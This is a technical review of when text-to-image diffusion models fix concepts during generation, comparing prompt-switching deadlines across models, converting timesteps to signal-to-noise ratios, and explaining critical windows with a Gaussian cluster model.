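Style and weather may have early deadlines partly because adding them changes more of the existing picture. A picture of a street always has some style and some time of day, so to make it a sketch at night, the model has to replace what the base prompt has already produced, usually across the whole image. To add glasses to a person without them, the model only has to change a small area of bare skin.

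This can't be the whole explanation, because everyone in a picture also has some apparent ethnicity, and the deadline for ethnicity was fairly late in two of the models. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing the deadline for adding glasses with the deadline for changing the colour of glasses already there. Both changes affect the same small area, but only the second has to replace an existing feature.

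The wording of the base prompt may also matter for style. Several of the prompts include "a realistic photo", so "sketch" may compete with a photographic look, as the new styles did in Wu and colleagues' tests. If the base prompt didn't mention a medium, it might be possible to switch styles later, although the model would probably still drift towards some default style.

### The same concept in different contexts

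Category averages hide large differences between contexts. In SDXL, a cat can be added to a living room later than a horse can, and animals have later deadlines in the countryside than in a living room. Scrubs have a later deadline in a hospital than in a street, while the reverse is true of a suit.

The timing also varies for people. A baby can be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, and the reverse is true for a teenager. Making a football player female or a cashier male requires an earlier switch than making the player male or the cashier female. Sammani and colleagues conclude that a concept must be added earlier when it is unusual in its context.

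This is probably because the base prompt prepares the picture for some concepts and not for others. A living room has a sofa or rug where a cat can lie, but a horse would have to displace the furniture. The horse is also much larger than the cat, so that comparison mixes familiarity with size. Scrubs are a better test because they are the same size in both places. A person in a hospital may already be wearing plain, pale clothing when the new word is added, and the model can turn it into scrubs with a small change.

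Seed filtering probably doesn't explain the difference between cats and horses. The model sometimes puts a cat in a living room when the prompt doesn't mention one, so the filter removes more of the seeds that favour cats. This should make cats look harder to add, but they could be added later than horses.

An early deadline may also have a cause unrelated to timing. A model may often fail to draw a horse in a living room even if "horse" is in the prompt from the start. The deadlines are the times at which the success rate crosses 50% and 70%, so a lower maximum success rate makes both earlier. In the invented example below, the success rate rises in a straight line from zero at τ = 0.3 to its maximum at τ = 0.8, and only the maximum differs between cases.

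| Highest possible success rate | τ50 | τ70 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

The two curves have the same timing, but the second concept seems to have an earlier deadline and a wider transition. Sammani and colleagues report the same pattern for unusual combinations, which have larger crossing times and often larger widths. Dividing each curve by its value at τ = 1 would show how much of the context effect remains. The problem is greatest for concepts that never reach 70%, because they have no τ70.

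Context also changes the timing of style. Adding a style stopped having any effect at about τ = 0.5 when the base prompt was a bowl of fruit, but worked for longer when it was a kitchen interior. For age, the average curves for two contexts were nearly the same, but an average could hide opposite shifts, like those of the baby and the teenager.

Adding two concepts together usually made little difference to how late each could be added. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers compared each concept's curve when added alone with its curve when added alongside another. The curves barely changed for a coat and snowy weather, or for "female" and "Asian". For "female" and "sketch", however, both concepts could be added later together than alone, so the deadline for a style can depend on what is added with it. Perhaps each word moves the image towards pictures in which the other is more common.

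### Choosing when to make an edit

Sammani and colleagues also used the CIS curves to edit images. Switching prompts earlier makes an edit more likely to succeed but changes more of the picture. To choose when to switch, they averaged the curves of related concepts, such as all the age groups, and picked the timestep at which the average reached a chosen success rate. They then generated the image again from the same seed and switched prompts at that timestep.

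They compared this with two existing editing methods on 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds per pair. NTI+P2P finds a way to regenerate a given picture and then edits it through its cross-attention maps. Stable Flow is a more recent method that, like PCI, needs no training. Three scores based on CLIP measure the results, and higher is better for each:

- **Preservation:** how similar the edited image is to the original
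- **Text match:** how well the edited image fits the new prompt
- **Direction:** whether the change in the image corresponds to the change in the text

| Method | Preservation | Text match | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.8666 | 0.2215 | 0.0979 |
| Stable Flow | 0.8324 | 0.2152 | 0.0631 |
| PCI at τ30 | 0.9343 | 0.2125 | 0.1014 |
| PCI at τ50 | 0.8885 | 0.2236 | 0.1387 |
| PCI at τ60 | 0.8625 | 0.2289 | 0.1531 |
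| PCI at τ70 | 0.8353 | 0.2341 | 0.1678 |
| PCI at τ90 | 0.7679 | 0.2449 | 0.1963 |

The paper recommends switching between τ50 and τ70 and claims that PCI outperforms both other methods on every measure. That claim holds at τ50. At τ60 and τ70, PCI preserves the original image less well than NTI+P2P, though it still scores higher on the other two measures. The paper's side-by-side pictures use τ60, where the difference in preservation is small.

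The result at τ50 also needs some caution, because by definition only about half of the insertions succeed there. A failed edit leaves the picture almost unchanged, which raises the average preservation score. At τ30, where most edits fail, preservation is very high and the direction score is still slightly higher than that of NTI+P2P. A fairer comparison would use the same judge for every method to identify the successful edits, then compare preservation among those images only.

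Even so, the table shows a clear trade-off. Each step in moving the switch from τ30 to τ90 improves both measures of the edit and lowers preservation. Sammani and colleagues acknowledge that no single success rate is best for all edits. Someone changing the weather may accept a different street, while someone adding glasses to a portrait probably wants to keep the face.

### Why removing a concept fails sooner

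The researchers also ran the test in reverse on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They started with the concept prompt, switched to the base prompt, and asked the judge whether the concept was still in the image. They call the result Concept Deletion Success, but the name is confusing because a *low* score means the deletion worked.

Deletion stopped working much earlier in the run than insertion, although the timing again varied between concepts. Sammani and colleagues explain that the concept prompt has influenced the image from the first step, so the model is already set to generate the concept when the prompt changes.

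As in the red cat example, the shorter prompt also doesn't conflict with the concept. An old person is still a person, so the denoiser can fully follow the prompt "a person" and keep the wrinkles.

The same difficulty arises in blocking unwanted content. *Concept Corrector* (2025) argues that neither editing the prompt nor negative guidance can remove features that an image already contains. Its method checks for the unwanted concept at two points during generation and, when it finds the concept, replaces the corresponding content inside the attention layers. At the second, later check, the replacement has to be stronger and cover the whole image.

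Sammani and colleagues don't use deletion as their main measure because they found it less stable and harder to interpret. One reason is that "deletion" covers different tasks. Switching from "night" to "morning" replaces one time of day with another, while removing a hat from the prompt puts nothing in its place. A base prompt may also produce the concept without naming it, as when a landscape prompt produces mountains, and then even a very early deletion would seem to fail.

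### "Can still be added" and "normally forms then"

Sammani and colleagues often describe the deadlines as the times at which concepts emerge. But a concept may normally form long before the last moment at which someone could have added it. The table shows what each test result implies about the text before and after a switch at τ:

| Result of a switch at τ | What it shows about the text |
|---|---|
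| Insertion works | The text after τ is enough to produce the concept |
| Insertion fails | The text before τ is needed |
| Deletion works | The text after τ is needed |
| Deletion fails | The text before τ is enough to produce the concept |

We can learn more about when a concept forms from an early deadline than from a late one. If "sketch" no longer works when added at τ = 0.7, then the steps before that point matter for a sketch style, at least with that base prompt. If glasses can still be added at τ = 0.5, the prompt doesn't have to mention them during the earlier steps, but we still don't know whether they normally appear at τ = 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 when the prompt mentions them throughout.

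Including a word in the prompt during either part of the run can also be enough to produce the concept, in which case neither part is necessary. For example, glasses, like the red of the cat, might still appear whether someone adds the word at τ = 0.6 or removes it there. This is probably common, because deletion tends to stop working well before insertion does.

Neither test measures when the concept becomes readable from the intermediate state. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) measures this by training a separate classifier at each of several times to predict the finished image's label from that state. Running such classifiers and both switch tests on the same seeds would give three timings for one concept in one model. A researcher could then check whether accessories form later than style or just remain easier to add.

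## Comparing models by signal-to-noise ratio instead of step number

Timings measured in steps are hard to compare across models because the same step number can correspond to very different amounts of noise. One model may therefore seem to fix a concept earlier than another only because their noise schedules differ.

### The same step under different schedules

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) halfway through a run can differ more than seventyfold depending on the noise schedule. It is about 0.085 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, 0.38 on Stable Diffusion's, and 1 in a rectified-flow model with evenly spaced noise levels. With the sampler that Tsui and colleagues describe, which lowers σ by a constant factor at each step, it is about 6.

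A schedule is easy to misjudge from its formula. The formula for the schedule of Ho and colleagues gives ᾱ = 0.08 at t = 500, so the signal loses more than 90% of its variance in the cleaner half of the timesteps. *Fractals made Practical* (Dooms, 2026), a mathematical study of denoising, instead describes this schedule as losing most of the signal near its noisy end.

The figure for Stable Diffusion comes from its released settings, in which the square root of β rises linearly:

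√β_t = √0.00085 + (t / 1000) · (√0.012 − √0.00085)

Multiplying the factors (1 − β) up to t = 500 gives ᾱ = 0.277, and 0.277 / 0.723 is about 0.38.

Many rectified-flow models also shift their schedule towards high noise. A shift of k replaces each noise weight σ with

σ′ = k · σ / (1 + (k − 1) · σ)

The timestep shift replaces each noise level σ with a level σ′ for which (1 − σ′) / σ′ equals (1 − σ) / σ divided by k. The SNR is the square of this ratio, so the shift divides it by k². Stable Diffusion 3 uses k = 3 for 1024 × 1024 pixel images in both training and sampling, so its SNR at any step is a ninth of what it would be without the shift.

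| t | Stable Diffusion | Rectified flow, no shift | Rectified flow, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 600 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 16 | 1.8 |

In the last column, t counts steps rather than noise. At t = 500, half of the steps remain, but σ is still 0.75.

In every row, a rectified-flow model without a shift has a clearer image than Stable Diffusion, and one with a shift of 3 has a noisier image. A claim such as "the object is settled by t = 600" therefore doesn't apply directly across these models. It may not hold even within one model, because changing one sampler setting changes the SNR at that step by a factor of nine.

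The schedules also start at different noise levels. Stable Diffusion's noisiest timestep still has an SNR of about 0.005, whereas rectified flow starts from pure noise. With a shift of 3, the first 17% of a rectified flow model's steps are noisier than anything in Stable Diffusion's schedule, so a finding about "the first tenth of denoising" in such a model has no counterpart in Stable Diffusion.

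### MATTE's stages on a noise scale

The map behind MATTE, which links each attribute to certain layers and timesteps, is a good test of what converting timesteps to SNR does. Agarwal and colleagues give the map's four stages in Stable Diffusion's timesteps. The table lists the stage boundaries in SNR and the part of a rectified-flow run that covers the same noise levels.

| Stage | What the prompt affects | SNR | Stable Diffusion | Rectified flow, no shift | Rectified flow, shift of 3 |
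|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout, colour, style | Below 0.04 | First 20% | First 16% | First 37% |
| 2 | Colour, style, object | 0.04 to 0.19 | 20% to 40% | 16% to 31% | 37% to 57% |
| 3 | Object | 0.19 to 3.1 | 40% to 80% | 31% to 64% | 57% to 84% |
| 4 | None of these | Above 3.1 | Last 20% | Last 36% | Last 16% |

In a 50-step run, the layout stage takes 10 steps in Stable Diffusion, about 8 in rectified flow without a shift, and about 19 in rectified flow with a shift of 3. If layout depends on noise level rather than step number, applying the rule "layout in the first 10 steps" to the shifted model would mean stopping at an SNR of only 0.007, with nearly half of the layout stage left.

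Converting timesteps to SNR also changes the relative size of the stages. The third stage spans twice as many timesteps as the second, while the SNR rises about fivefold during the second and sixteenfold during the third. The prompt can therefore affect the object over a much wider range of noise levels than the evenly numbered timesteps suggest.

These conversions start from a result on one U-Net, and a transformer may behave differently. Nobody has checked whether the layout in Stable Diffusion 3.5 settles at an SNR of 0.04. A test of this should cover the steps around 19 as well as those around 10.

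### Do rectified-flow models fix concepts earlier?

Sammani and colleagues conclude that rectified-flow models fix concepts much earlier than the other models they tested, and with sharper transitions. For accessories, the deadline τ50 (larger means earlier) is 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.41 in SDXL.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it is unclear whether τ measures the noise weight σ or counts steps. In an appendix, Sammani and colleagues list timesteps spaced 20 apart for this model and define τ as t/1000, which, taken literally, makes τ equal to σ. But they also write that they kept the scheduler released with each Stable Diffusion model. If that scheduler applies a shift, the noise levels can't be evenly spaced, so the listed values must be step counts. The step count seems more likely, but the appendix doesn't mention a shift, so it makes sense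 to do the calculation both ways.

The SNRs below don't appear in the paper. They are calculated from the schedule formulas, assuming that SDXL uses the same schedule as Stable Diffusion.

| Model | τ50 | SNR at τ50 | τ70 | SNR at τ70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if τ is the noise level | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
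| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if τ is the share of steps left, with a shift of 3 | 0.53 | 0.087 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

If τ is the noise level, the order reverses. Accessories can then be added to a clearer image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in either older model, and its "early" deadline comes from the schedule. The same conversion affects the other categories. The deadline for physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.69, would correspond to about 0.59 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the schedule alone can account for a difference of a tenth of the scale.

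If τ counts steps under a shift of 3, the original order holds and the gap becomes much larger. Stable Diffusion 3.5 would stop accepting accessories at an SNR almost six times lower than Stable Diffusion 2.1 would. Any shift above about 1.25 preserves this order.

The reversal is also less certain than reporting two digits implies, because the τ50 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a standard deviation of 0.05 across combinations of concept and prompt. If τ is the noise level, the SNR range within one standard deviation is about 0.5 to 1.2, and its lower end almost reaches the value for Stable Diffusion 2.1. With a shift of 3, the range is 0.06 to 0.13, well below that value.

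The sharper transitions claimed for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mostly disappear under both readings when measured by SNR. On the τ scale, the transition for accessories is a quarter narrower in Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.09) than in the older models (0.12). But between τ70 and τ50, the SNR rises by a factor of 2.25 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 2.2 in SDXL and 2.1 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. A shift doesn't affect this factor, because it divides the SNR at both ends by the same number. The remaining difference is about as large as the error from rounding τ to two digits. Other categories might still show a real difference.

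The original finding may be useful for editing images whichever reading is right. If τ counts steps, a Stable Diffusion 3.5 user does have to change the prompt earlier in the run. But unless we know the shift, the numbers can't support the stronger claim that training with rectified flow makes a model commit to concepts at a higher noise level.

### Why the resolution also matters

Converting step numbers to SNR removes the differences between noise schedules, but image size still affects how much is visible at a given SNR. Averaging neighbouring pixels or latent positions reduces noise, and a larger image has more of them in each part of the picture. A face that fills a quarter of the frame is therefore clearer in a large image than in a small one with the same SNR.

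Hoogeboom and colleagues noticed this as a practical problem. With the usual schedule, large images keep their global structure through most of the noising process, so the model has only a short part of each run in which to decide it. They suggest choosing a reference size, such as 64 × 64, and lowering the SNR for an image of d × d pixels to compensate:

SNR_d(t) = SNR_64(t) · (64 / d)²

For a 128 × 128 image, the factor is 1/4, which cancels the fourfold gain in SNR from averaging the image down to 64 × 64. For a 512 × 512 image, the factor is 1/64.

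The resolution correction was applied to the cosine schedule, in which SNR(t) = 1 / tan²(πt/2) and t runs from 1 to 0. Without the correction, the 64 × 64 thumbnail of a 512 × 512 image reaches an SNR of 1 when the full image is at 1/64, which happens at t = 0.92, after 8% of the run. With the correction, it happens halfway through. In a timing experiment, the layout would appear to form almost at once in the uncorrected version and near the middle in the corrected one, although the thumbnail has the same amount of noise at both points.

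The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 reached a similar rule by asking how well one can estimate the brightness of an image that has the same value c everywhere. With n pixels, the average estimates c with an error of

(σ / (1 − σ)) · (1 / √n)

Shifting the schedule by k = √(m/n) keeps this error the same when the image goes from n to m pixels. Doubling the width and height therefore requires a shift of 2, which divides the SNR by four, as in Hoogeboom and colleagues' rule.

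For going from 256 × 256 pixels, the size used in early training, to 1024 × 1024, the formula gives a shift of 4. Real pictures aren't uniform, so the developers also compared several values in a study of human preferences. People strongly preferred images made with shifts above 1.5 but cared less about differences among the higher values, and the developers chose 3. Dooms argues on theoretical grounds that the resolution shift approximates the solution to an optimisation problem. Both results concern how to build a good sampler, not when concepts form.

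Resolution affects the comparison of accessories too. Stable Diffusion 2.1 comes in versions for images of 512 and 768 pixels across, with latents of 64 × 64 and 96 × 96. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally make images of 1024 pixels, with latents of 128 × 128. A pair of glasses that covers the same share of the picture then spans four times as many latent positions as in the smaller version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Adjusting the SNRs at τ50 to a grid of 64 × 64 gives:

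- **Stable Diffusion 2.1:** 0.50 for the smaller version, 1.1 for the larger
- **SDXL:** 2.8
- **Stable Diffusion 3.5:** 3.1 if τ is the noise level, 0.35 if it counts steps under a shift of 3

The order of the models still depends on whether τ is a step count or a noise level. If it is a step count, Stable Diffusion 3.5 still has the earliest deadline for adding accessories, but the gap between it and the smaller version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 shrinks from a factor of almost six to 1.4. If it is a noise level, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL have nearly the same deadline, and accessories can be added much later in both than in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

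The same adjustment brings two earlier results closer together. Choi and colleagues' content stage, measured on 256 × 256 images, corresponds to SNRs from 0.16 to 16 on a 64 × 64 grid. In MATTE, the stages for layout, colour and style end at 0.19, and only the object still responds to the prompt from there to 3.1. Thus, the noise level at which only coarse features survive in Choi and colleagues' experiment is about the same as the level at which layout and colour stop responding to the prompt in MATTE. This agreement may be partly luck, because Choi and colleagues set their limits by eye, and a latent holds more information than a thumbnail, with several numbers at each position that also encode detail.

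Differences in latents limit how well newer models can be compared with older ones by signal-to-noise ratio. Stable Diffusion 3's latents have 16 numbers at each position, while the older models' latents have four. The extra numbers preserve more of the image, and nobody has worked out how to account for them when comparing noise levels.

### Moving a recipe from FLUX to PixelDiT

*Moore, Escher, Penrose* (Feldman and Shocher, October 2026) provided a practical test of whether noise levels transfer between models. It generates pictures that contain themselves, like M. C. Escher's *Print Gallery*, in which a man looks at a print of the town he is in. The method interrupts generation at set noise levels, converts the state to a predicted clean image, warps it, adds fresh noise and continues. The timing matters because the model has to draw the scene and its smaller copies so that they join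 up.

The method was developed on FLUX.1-dev with 128 steps. From σ = 0.95 (step 19) to σ = 0.87 (step 41), it plants a smaller copy of the scene at every step. It first twists the picture at σ = 0.87, undoes the twist nine steps later, and applies it for the last time at σ = 0.5 (step 97). Signal and noise are equally strong at σ = 0.5, which the run reaches only after three-quarters of its steps. A shift of 3.1 would produce roughly the same pairs of steps and noise levels, so the last column of the conversion table also describes FLUX.1-dev fairly well.

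Feldman and Shocher then tried the recipe on PixelDiT, a smaller transformer that also uses rectified flow but works directly on pixels. With the same values of σ, the images came out hazy. PixelDiT's predicted images were closer to their final form at each noise level, so the warps came too late. To find better values, they measured how strongly each model's predicted image correlated with the finished one and used that correlation to match the noise levels. The new values restored the contrast and kept the nested copies. The last column is calculated from the rectified flow formula.

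| Operation | σ in FLUX.1-dev | Matching σ in PixelDiT | SNR in FLUX.1-dev relative to PixelDiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the smaller copies | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.6 times |
| First twist | 0.87 | 0.92 | 3 times |
| Optional final re-noising | 0.75 | 0.82 | 2.3 times |
| Last twist | 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 times |

The shift is in the direction the averaging argument predicts. Both models make 1024 × 1024 pixel images, but FLUX.1-dev denoises a 128 × 128 latent and PixelDiT denoises all the pixels, so PixelDiT can average over 64 times as many positions. However, the shift is much smaller than predicted, since a factor of 64 would have moved σ = 0.5 to about 0.89 instead of 0.69. The observed factor also changes from row to row, whereas a constant shift would keep it the same, although rounding makes the factor in the first row imprecise.

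Even two rectified-flow models at the same image size don't reach the same stage at the same SNR. We can't separate the causes because the networks differ in size, training and what they denoise, and Feldman and Shocher judged the results by looking at examples.

Their solution also suggests comparing models at points where their predicted images are equally close to the finished ones. This works well for moving an editing recipe between models. It would work poorly for finding out which model forms images earlier, because the matching removes most of that difference. Researchers could still use it to check whether colour settles before pose at the same overall stage of completion.

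### Where similarity to the prompt levels off

*CAST* (Yu and Lu, September 2026) measures when three recent models settle the layout of an image, using the same image size and number of steps for each. Yu and Lu wanted to improve image models with reinforcement learning, which tries random variations and rewards the better ones. They first needed to know when each model settles the layout, because varying it is useful only before then.

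They computed the predicted clean image at each of 50 steps and used CLIP to measure how well it matched the prompt. The similarity rises steeply at first and then levels off. Yu and Lu fitted a smooth curve s(τ) to the average scores and took the point where it bends most sharply, using the standard formula for curvature:

κ(τ) = |s″(τ)| / (1 + s′(τ)²)^(3/2)

In their notation, τ runs the other way, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The bend came at 11% of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. The predicted images at these points already showed the main layout.

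Converting step numbers to SNR could not bring the three models closer together if they all used the same shift, because the same formula would apply to all of them and different steps would still correspond to different noise levels. Without any shift, the bends would lie at SNRs of about 0.015, 0.027 and 0.07. A shift of 3 would divide all three by nine, so the SNR for FLUX.2-dev would still be more than four times that for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

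Converting step numbers to SNR could narrow the gap between the models only if they used different shifts. For the bends to fall at the same SNR, FLUX.2-dev's shift would have to be about 2.2 times that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and Qwen-Image-2512's about 1.3 times. The paper gives the results as shares of the run and doesn't list the shifts, so the gap could come from the schedules, the networks or both.

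Converting these numbers is also a problem because the sharpest bend in a curve depends on how the axes are scaled. Plotting the same similarities against the logarithm of the SNR would stretch some parts of the curve and compress others, which could move the bend to a different step. Even multiplying the CLIP scores by ten could move it. Comparing the models by noise level would require redrawing the curves and locating the bends again, or using a criterion that doesn't depend on the scaling, such as the point where the similarity reaches 90% of its final value.

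The bend measures when the prompt's content becomes readable, but the layout may still change after that point. Yu and Lu used the bend to choose when to add random variation, limiting it to the first 11 steps in FLUX.2-dev and steps 2 to 7 in Qwen-Image-2512. Their method improved how well both models followed complicated prompts. But the rival reinforcement-learning methods used the same range of steps, so the improvement doesn't show that this range was the best one.

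A smaller experiment in the same paper uses only FLUX.2-dev, so it avoids the problem of comparing models. Yu and Lu generated 64 images for each of ten difficult prompts and recorded the activity of the attention heads at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21. They checked how strongly this activity differed between images that met a requirement and images that didn't. For spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another, the difference was largest at step 3 and then declined. For the number of objects, it was clearest at step 7. For attributes, it was widespread from step 7 onwards.

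This order fits the idea that arrangement comes first. It also shows that some information about the arrangement is present at step 3, well before the bend at around step 10. Step numbers are adequate here because all the images come from one model with one schedule.

### What the step number still captures

SNR describes the state of the noisy image, but a sampler visits only a limited number of states, and the prompt can act only when it does. At each step of a simple rectified-flow sampler, the network estimates a direction v, and the image moves along it until the next noise level:

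x_next = x + (σ_next − σ) · v

Guidance changes v once per step. The total distance from a given σ to zero is the same whether the sampler takes four steps or 50, so extra steps let the network process the updated image and correct its direction more often, rather than simply adding more guidance. If the prompt is switched with many steps left, the model can turn a grey patch into a vague hat, then detect that shape and refine it, whereas with one step left it has to make the whole change from a blurred estimate.

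Two runs that switch prompts at the same SNR can have very different numbers of steps left, and so different amounts of denoising to do in each step. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the deadline for accessories (the latest switch that still succeeds) is at an SNR of 0.5, when a 50-step run has 23 steps left. At the same SNR, a 50-step run of a rectified-flow model would have about 29 steps left without a timestep shift and 16 with a shift of 3. If success depends on how many steps the network has to respond to the new prompt, we shouldn't expect these runs to have the same deadline in SNR.

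When a model needs only a few steps, experiments can't locate a change precisely in SNR. With four steps at evenly spaced noise levels, the network receives images only at SNRs of 0, 0.11, 1 and 9. A deadline at an SNR of 0.5 would just mean that the new prompt has to be in use by the second step. With a shift of 3, the SNRs are 0, 0.012, 0.11 and 1, and the same deadline would fall at the third step. An SNR with two decimal places would overstate the precision of such a result, so it is better to report the step number. Mazur and colleagues removed a cat by intervening in the first two of four steps but not in the last two, and their result locates the change no more precisely than that.

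Some evidence suggests that guidance interacts with the schedule. Hoogeboom and colleagues found that schedules shifted for large images work only with a little guidance. For text-to-image generation, they recommend a schedule whose shift changes during the run, so that the sampler divides its time more evenly between coarse and fine features. They don't report how this affects when concepts form, but their findings suggest that matching SNR at a single point isn't enough to compare models if the steps on either side are spaced differently.

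Guidance settings are also hard to match. FLUX.1-dev was trained to imitate the effect of guidance, so it takes the guidance strength as an input and evaluates the network once per step. Models with classifier-free guidance combine two estimates at each step. A strength of 3.5 therefore may not have the same effect in FLUX.1-dev as in other models.

Changing the shift within a single model would test whether noise level or the number of steps left determines when a concept can still be added. Suppose Stable Diffusion 3.5 did run with a shift of 3 and accessories had to be added by τ = 0.53, which is after about 23 of 50 steps, at an SNR of 0.087. Without the shift, the model would reach the same SNR after about 11 steps. If noise level determines the deadline, it should move from step 23 to step 11. If the deadline stays near step 23, the number of steps left matters more. If it falls in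 between, timing experiments need to report both.

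## Why features are decided in narrow windows: the mathematical account

Noise falls gradually during generation, yet some features of the final image seem to be decided within a small part of the run. Li and Chen (2024) named these short periods critical windows. A simple model of image data explains why they exist and predicts the SNR at which each one occurs.

### Two clusters of images

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. Each image is a long list of numbers, and so a point in a space with many dimensions. The cats form a round Gaussian cloud centred on μ, the dogs form another centred on −μ, and both clouds have a variance of one in every direction. The length ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the two centres. Noise enters through the formula

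x_t = e^(−t) · x_0 + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · z

where z is Gaussian noise. This is the mixing formula of Ho and colleagues with ᾱ = e^(−2t). Here t is a continuous measure of noise, not a numbered timestep. It is 0 for a clean image and has no upper limit.

Noising moves the centres to m = e^(−t) · μ and −m, but each cloud keeps a variance of one, because e^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−2t)) = 1. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at x_t gives the probability that a noisy point started as a cat:

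P(cat | x_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 m·x_t))

The exponent contains the log odds, 2 m·x_t. For a noised cat, x_t equals m plus random noise of variance one. The log odds therefore average 2a², with a standard deviation of 2a, where a = e^(−t) · ‖μ‖ is the length of m. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* derives the same relation for any pair of Gaussian clusters. The probability depends on the noise only through a:

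| a | t | Average log odds | Average probability of "cat" for a noised cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ln‖μ‖ + 2.3 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | ln‖μ‖ + 0.7 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | ln‖μ‖ | 2 | 78% |
| 2 | ln‖μ‖ − 0.7 | 8 | 97% |
| 3 | ln‖μ‖ − 1.1 | 18 | 99.8% |

The last column is also the chance that a perfect model, given a noised image of a cat to restore, produces a cat. Most of the change happens between a = 0.5 and a = 2, a span of about 1.4 in t. The centre of this window, t = ln‖μ‖, depends on the distance between the clusters, but its width doesn't.

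The ideal predicted clean image shows how the choice builds up:

x̂_0 = e^(−t) · x_t + (1 − e^(−2t)) · tanh(m·x_t) · μ

The function tanh ranges from −1 to 1. Before the window it is close to zero, so the prediction is a blend of cat and dog. Inside the window, a slight lean towards "cat" in x_t makes the prediction more cat-like. The next step moves x_t towards that prediction, and the lean grows. After the window, tanh is close to 1 or −1, so the denoiser predicts one animal or the other.

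The table applies this to a large and a small difference. At t = ln‖μ‖, the SNR is 1 / (‖μ‖² − 1).

| ‖μ‖ | t at the centre | SNR at the centre | SNR from a = 0.5 to a = 2 | Timesteps on the schedule of Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 to 0.010 | about 855 to 675 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.125 | 0.029 to 0.80 | about 595 to 280 |

The model settles the larger difference at a much higher noise level, and has nearly finished before the choice over the smaller one begins.

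These windows are only relatively narrow, since they take up 18% and 31% of the timesteps. *The Entropic Signature* shows that how narrow a window looks also depends on how one measures noise. Suppose ‖μ‖ grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. On the t scale, the window's centre moves out to about ½ ln d while its width stays the same, so the window narrows relative to the centre's value. On the scale of σ, the noise added to a full-strength image, the centre and width both grow in proportion to √d, so the relative width stays the same. On either scale, the SNR rises by a similar factor during the window.

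### What the theorems guarantee

Real data has more than two clusters, and they aren't round. Li and Chen therefore study an experiment that works for many kinds of data. For example, one could add noise up to t to images of brown cats, then restore them with a model of all images. With little noise, the results are still brown cats, but with a lot of noise they could be anything. In between, there may be a range of t in which the results are still cats, but of every colour.

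They prove that this range lies between two times. At T_lower, noise has made brown cats nearly indistinguishable from cats in general. At T_upper, noised cats begin to overlap with noised images of other things. For round clusters with a variance of one, the bounds are

T_lower = ln w + ln(1/ε)

T_upper = ln Δ − ln 4 − a slowly varying correction

Here w is the largest distance from the centre of a brown-cat cluster to the centre of any cat cluster, and Δ is the smallest distance between a cat cluster and a non-cat cluster. The error ε limits the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The range exists only if cats differ clearly more from other images than from each other.

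The general version of this theorem assumes that each cluster has a single peak and falls away at least as fast as some Gaussian. It also assumes a perfect denoiser and infinitely small sampling steps, and its error bound grows with the number of dimensions. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removes the assumption about shape and the dependence on dimension, and requires only that each noisier version of an image depends on the version just before it.

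The proof has two parts. First, once noise has made brown cats and all cats look alike, no later processing can separate them, so restoring either group gives nearly the same results. Second, the restored images are nearly all cats, because the noised cats still don't overlap with anything else.

For the two round clusters, they calculate where the choice begins and ends:

T_before = ln‖μ‖ + ln 2 + ln(1/ε)

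T_after = ln‖μ‖ − ln ln(1/(2ε²))

Generation runs from high t to low t, so it reaches T_before first. If a cat image is noised to a time above T_before and then denoised, the result is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, up to an error of about ε. If the image is noised only to a time below T_after, the result is almost certainly a cat.

These guarantees are too loose to predict the step at which a particular feature will settle. With ε = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = 20, they put the choice between t = 6.0 and t = 1.6, or SNRs of 0.000006 and 0.04. The first is noisier than any timestep on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, and the range is several hundred times wider than the one in the table above. With ‖μ‖ = 3, T_after is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing, although the proof supports a slightly better bound that gives t = 0.42. The theorems are useful mainly because they show that the window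 has a fixed width around ln‖μ‖, even in very high dimensions.

### A sequence of choices

When small clusters sit inside larger ones, each level of grouping has its own window. Li and Chen simulated four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, so neighbours are 200 apart and the two pairs about 30,000 apart. By the two-cluster rule, the window for choosing between neighbours is centred at t = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and the window for choosing between pairs at t = ln 15,000 ≈ 9.6. The theory predicts that a point from the second cluster, noised to a t between these values and then restored, will land in either of the two left-hand clusters but almost never on the right, and the simulation matched this prediction.

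Generation reverses this order, so the sampler first settles on the left or right pair and later on one cluster within it. Li and Chen describe such data as a tree, with the whole dataset at the root and single clusters at the leaves, and prove that adding more noise leads from a leaf back towards the root. In an image model, the root might divide into indoor and outdoor scenes, and a later branch into brown and grey cats.

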